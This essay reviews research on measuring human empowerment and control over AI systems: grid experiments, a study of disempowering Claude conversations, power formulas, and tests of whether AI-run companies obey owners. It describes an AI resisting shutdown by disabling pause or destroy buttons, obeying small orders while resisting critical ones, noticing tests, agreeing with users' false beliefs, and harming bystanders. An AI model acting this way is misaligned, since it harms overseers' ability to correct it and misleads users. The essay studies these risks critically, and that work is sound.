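In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a third party. They generated 400 small grids, each with a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. They then measured whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that moved at random.

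In grids where the assistant could freeze the bystander for three turns, assistants trained to pursue the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of grids, and those trained to increase the user's empowerment reduced it in 27%. The results for other kinds of grid fell between these two figures. Yang and colleagues think the assistants pursuing the user's goal froze the bystander because its movements interfered with that goal. In some other grids, an assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then sat on the goal. No assistant had the goal of harming the bystander, but none took the bystander's losses into account.

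Yang and colleagues count any loss of empowerment as disempowerment, so these rates measure how often bystanders lost empowerment, not how much they lost. One remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 grids where the bystander had lost out, this helped the bystander in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did worse. An AI that serves one of 100 competing groups could disempower the other 99 in the same way, and its own group would do worse if the AI stopped.

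### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. The researchers used Claude to sort the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time.

Researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk was that of forming false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with people who believed they were victims of a conspiracy. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1%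 of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the harm had actually happened. About one conversation in 2,000 showed someone adopting a distorted belief, and about one in 5,500 showed someone acting against their own values, such as a person who regretted sending a message Claude wrote. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following an AI's advice don't always come back to say so.

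This study is much closer to real life than a grid, but it doesn't measure influence. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, a prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values is empowered, while a deceived millionaire is not. The study is more about whether people's judgement stays their own than about how much power they have to act on it.

### More options and a smaller share

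None of these measures gives a person's share of influence. Empowerment and Heitzig and Potham's measure both score what one person can do, so a person's score can rise while a rival's faster gains reduce that person's share.

Suppose Ruth and a rival each have $1,000. Ruth can buy any one of 100 goods in the shops. There is also one plot of land, and each person's chance of getting it is proportional to their money. An AI then makes Ruth four times as rich and her rival 36 times as rich.

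| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's money | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Her rival's money | $1,000 | $36,000 |
| Goods Ruth can choose from | 100 | 400 |
| Ruth's chance of getting the land | 50% | 10% |
| Ruth's power, by Heitzig and Potham's formula | 6.6 bits | 8.6 bits |

The formula accounts for the rival, since Ruth's chance of getting the land is part of the sum. But the land is only one goal among hundreds, so 300 extra goods far outweigh its loss. If the land stands for distant galaxies, and Christiano is right that the long-run future depends on how people and AI divide them, Ruth has lost four fifths of what she could expect.

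A judge who gave the land more weight than the goods would need to know what Ruth will care about. Christiano asks for flexible influence because people don't yet know what they will eventually care about.

Another option is to score the rival's empowerment too and compare the two scores, which would at least show whether the rival was gaining faster. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) already applies a version of empowerment to AI systems. The comparison still wouldn't give Ruth's share of influence, because bits of empowerment don't add up to a fixed total that she and her rival divide between them.

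Heitzig and Potham recognise that an AI which raises people's power might raise its own even more. For example, it might tell people everything its research found, but only the AI might understand some of the results. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power also rises. It isn't a problem by their measure, but it could be a very serious one by Christiano's.

### Owning a company without controlling it

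Adding up what people own can be a poor way to measure their influence, because ownership and control can differ widely. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public is a clear example. The company's October 2026 filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through a single special share. A separate trust would elect most of the board.

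Suppose an investor bought a fifth of the company. They would be entitled to a fifth of any profits it paid out, but if the founders vote together, the investor can't change the result of any ordinary vote, so their empowerment in these votes is zero. A judge who counted ownership would credit them with a fifth of the company's influence. The formula is more accurate here, which is a good reason to use it alongside a count of what people own.

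Legal control can also be hard to trace. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the arrangement before the sale. The trust held one share, which let it choose four of the seven directors, and the company's certificate of incorporation gave other shareholders no way to override it. Any rule for dissolving the trust must therefore be in the trust's own agreement, which isn't public, so an evaluator could read every published document and still not know who had final control.

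Lawyers could settle that question by reading one more contract, but no contract would show whether a company run by AI systems still follows its owners' orders.

### Whether a power-seeker's reasoning is enough

Christiano hopes that an aligned AI can judge how a plan affects human influence without a formula for measuring it. A rival AI that wants to shape the far future has to work out which positions would give it more power, so an equally capable aligned AI should be able to do the same for people.

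*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives some support for the idea that a plan's effect on human influence can be measured. In one of its definitions, an agent has more power if it can bring about everything it could before and something else. The paper proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to pick the action that leads to more power in this sense. Agents with very different goals would therefore have reason to learn to recognise power.

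This definition doesn't determine whether a plan increases influence when the plan adds some options and removes others, as nearly every real plan does. A paperclip maximiser can compare the resulting positions by how many paperclips each would lead to. An AI that works for people has no such goal, so it must guess which options they will want.

The AI also has to judge how useful a position would be to people. A paperclip maximiser can consider what it would do with a chip factory, but a human owner might be unable to run the same factory without AI systems that might not obey her. So the maximiser's reasoning probably transfers well to judging the value of money, land and computing power, which are useful to almost anyone, and less well to judging whether people really control them.

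A rival that misjudges its own power is likely to lose something as a result, so training or competition can correct the mistake. But an AI that overestimates Ruth's power may never discover the mistake, and Ruth may not either. An AI that judged her power correctly would still have to report it honestly.

### What people could check for themselves

Evaluators can check some things without trusting the AI's estimate. They can look up bank balances, land ownership and voting rights. They can also test control by giving orders and seeing whether they are followed.

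Suppose the director of a company run by AI tosses a coin every month to choose between two suppliers. If the company uses the chosen supplier for 20 months in a row, the director almost certainly controls that decision, since a company that ignored the coin would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it every time. The director's empowerment over the choice is then 1 bit. If the company uses the same supplier whatever the coin shows, the director's empowerment is zero. The test doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI works.

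An AI could obey every small order and resist only the one that mattered, such as an order to shut down. It might also recognise that it was being tested. Some decisions, such as whether to go to war, are too important to make at random.

Asking people whether they feel in control is less reliable. In user feedback sent to Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. We can't tell from a rating whether someone enjoyed being told they were right or really wanted to leave a decision to somebody else.

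*ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends scoring several aspects of human agency separately instead of combining them into one number. It notes that an AI can complete a task and still leave someone worse off by hiding important tradeoffs, putting pressure on them, making decisions hard to reverse or doing their thinking for them. With separate scores, a large gain in one area would be less likely to hide a loss in another, but the judge would still have to decide which losses are acceptable.

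### Raising the score without giving people power

Suppose Ruth has two separate choices with two options each, one about who governs her country and one between tea and coffee at breakfast. Each choice is worth 1 bit, so her power is 2 bits. An AI that chooses plans by their score would prefer a plan that took away her vote and offered her 16 drinks, because that would raise her power to 4 bits. The formula gives government and breakfast the same weight because Heitzig and Potham treat all possible goals alike, partly so that the AI doesn't have to know what people want. Their protection for a person's last choice wouldn't help Ruth, because she could still choose a drink.

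The AI could also get a high score because its model of people is wrong. If it assumes Ruth can understand a 10,000-page contract, it will count options she could never use. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce such convenient but inaccurate models, leading to "wishful thinking" about how people behave. They also expect that an AI might deliberately give people false beliefs about one another when this would help those people achieve more of their goals.

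Their most worrying result concerns a robot with a pause button and a button that destroys it. They find that in most cases the robot would leave the pause button working and disable the other one, because destroying the robot would permanently take away the help it gives, which counts as a loss of human power. It might disable the pause button too if people would lose a great deal while it was paused. So the more useful the AI became, the more reason it would have to stop people from switching it off.

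Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this is undesirable, since the robot would do it only when it increased people's power as their formula measures it. That defence is weak if people are worried about the formula itself. If people can't turn off the machine that makes them powerful, they have that power only as long as the machine keeps serving them.

They suggest two precautions. One is to have the AI favour high-scoring plans without always choosing the highest, which leaves some room for errors in the formula. The other is to have it assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even try to reduce people's power. Plans that left Ruth unable to manage without the AI would then score worse, and a working off-switch would probably be worth more to her.

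The second precaution seems more useful than the first for judging plans, because it concerns what people would still have if the AI failed them. The AI would again have to predict this, but people could check part of the prediction by switching the AI off for a day and seeing what they could still do.
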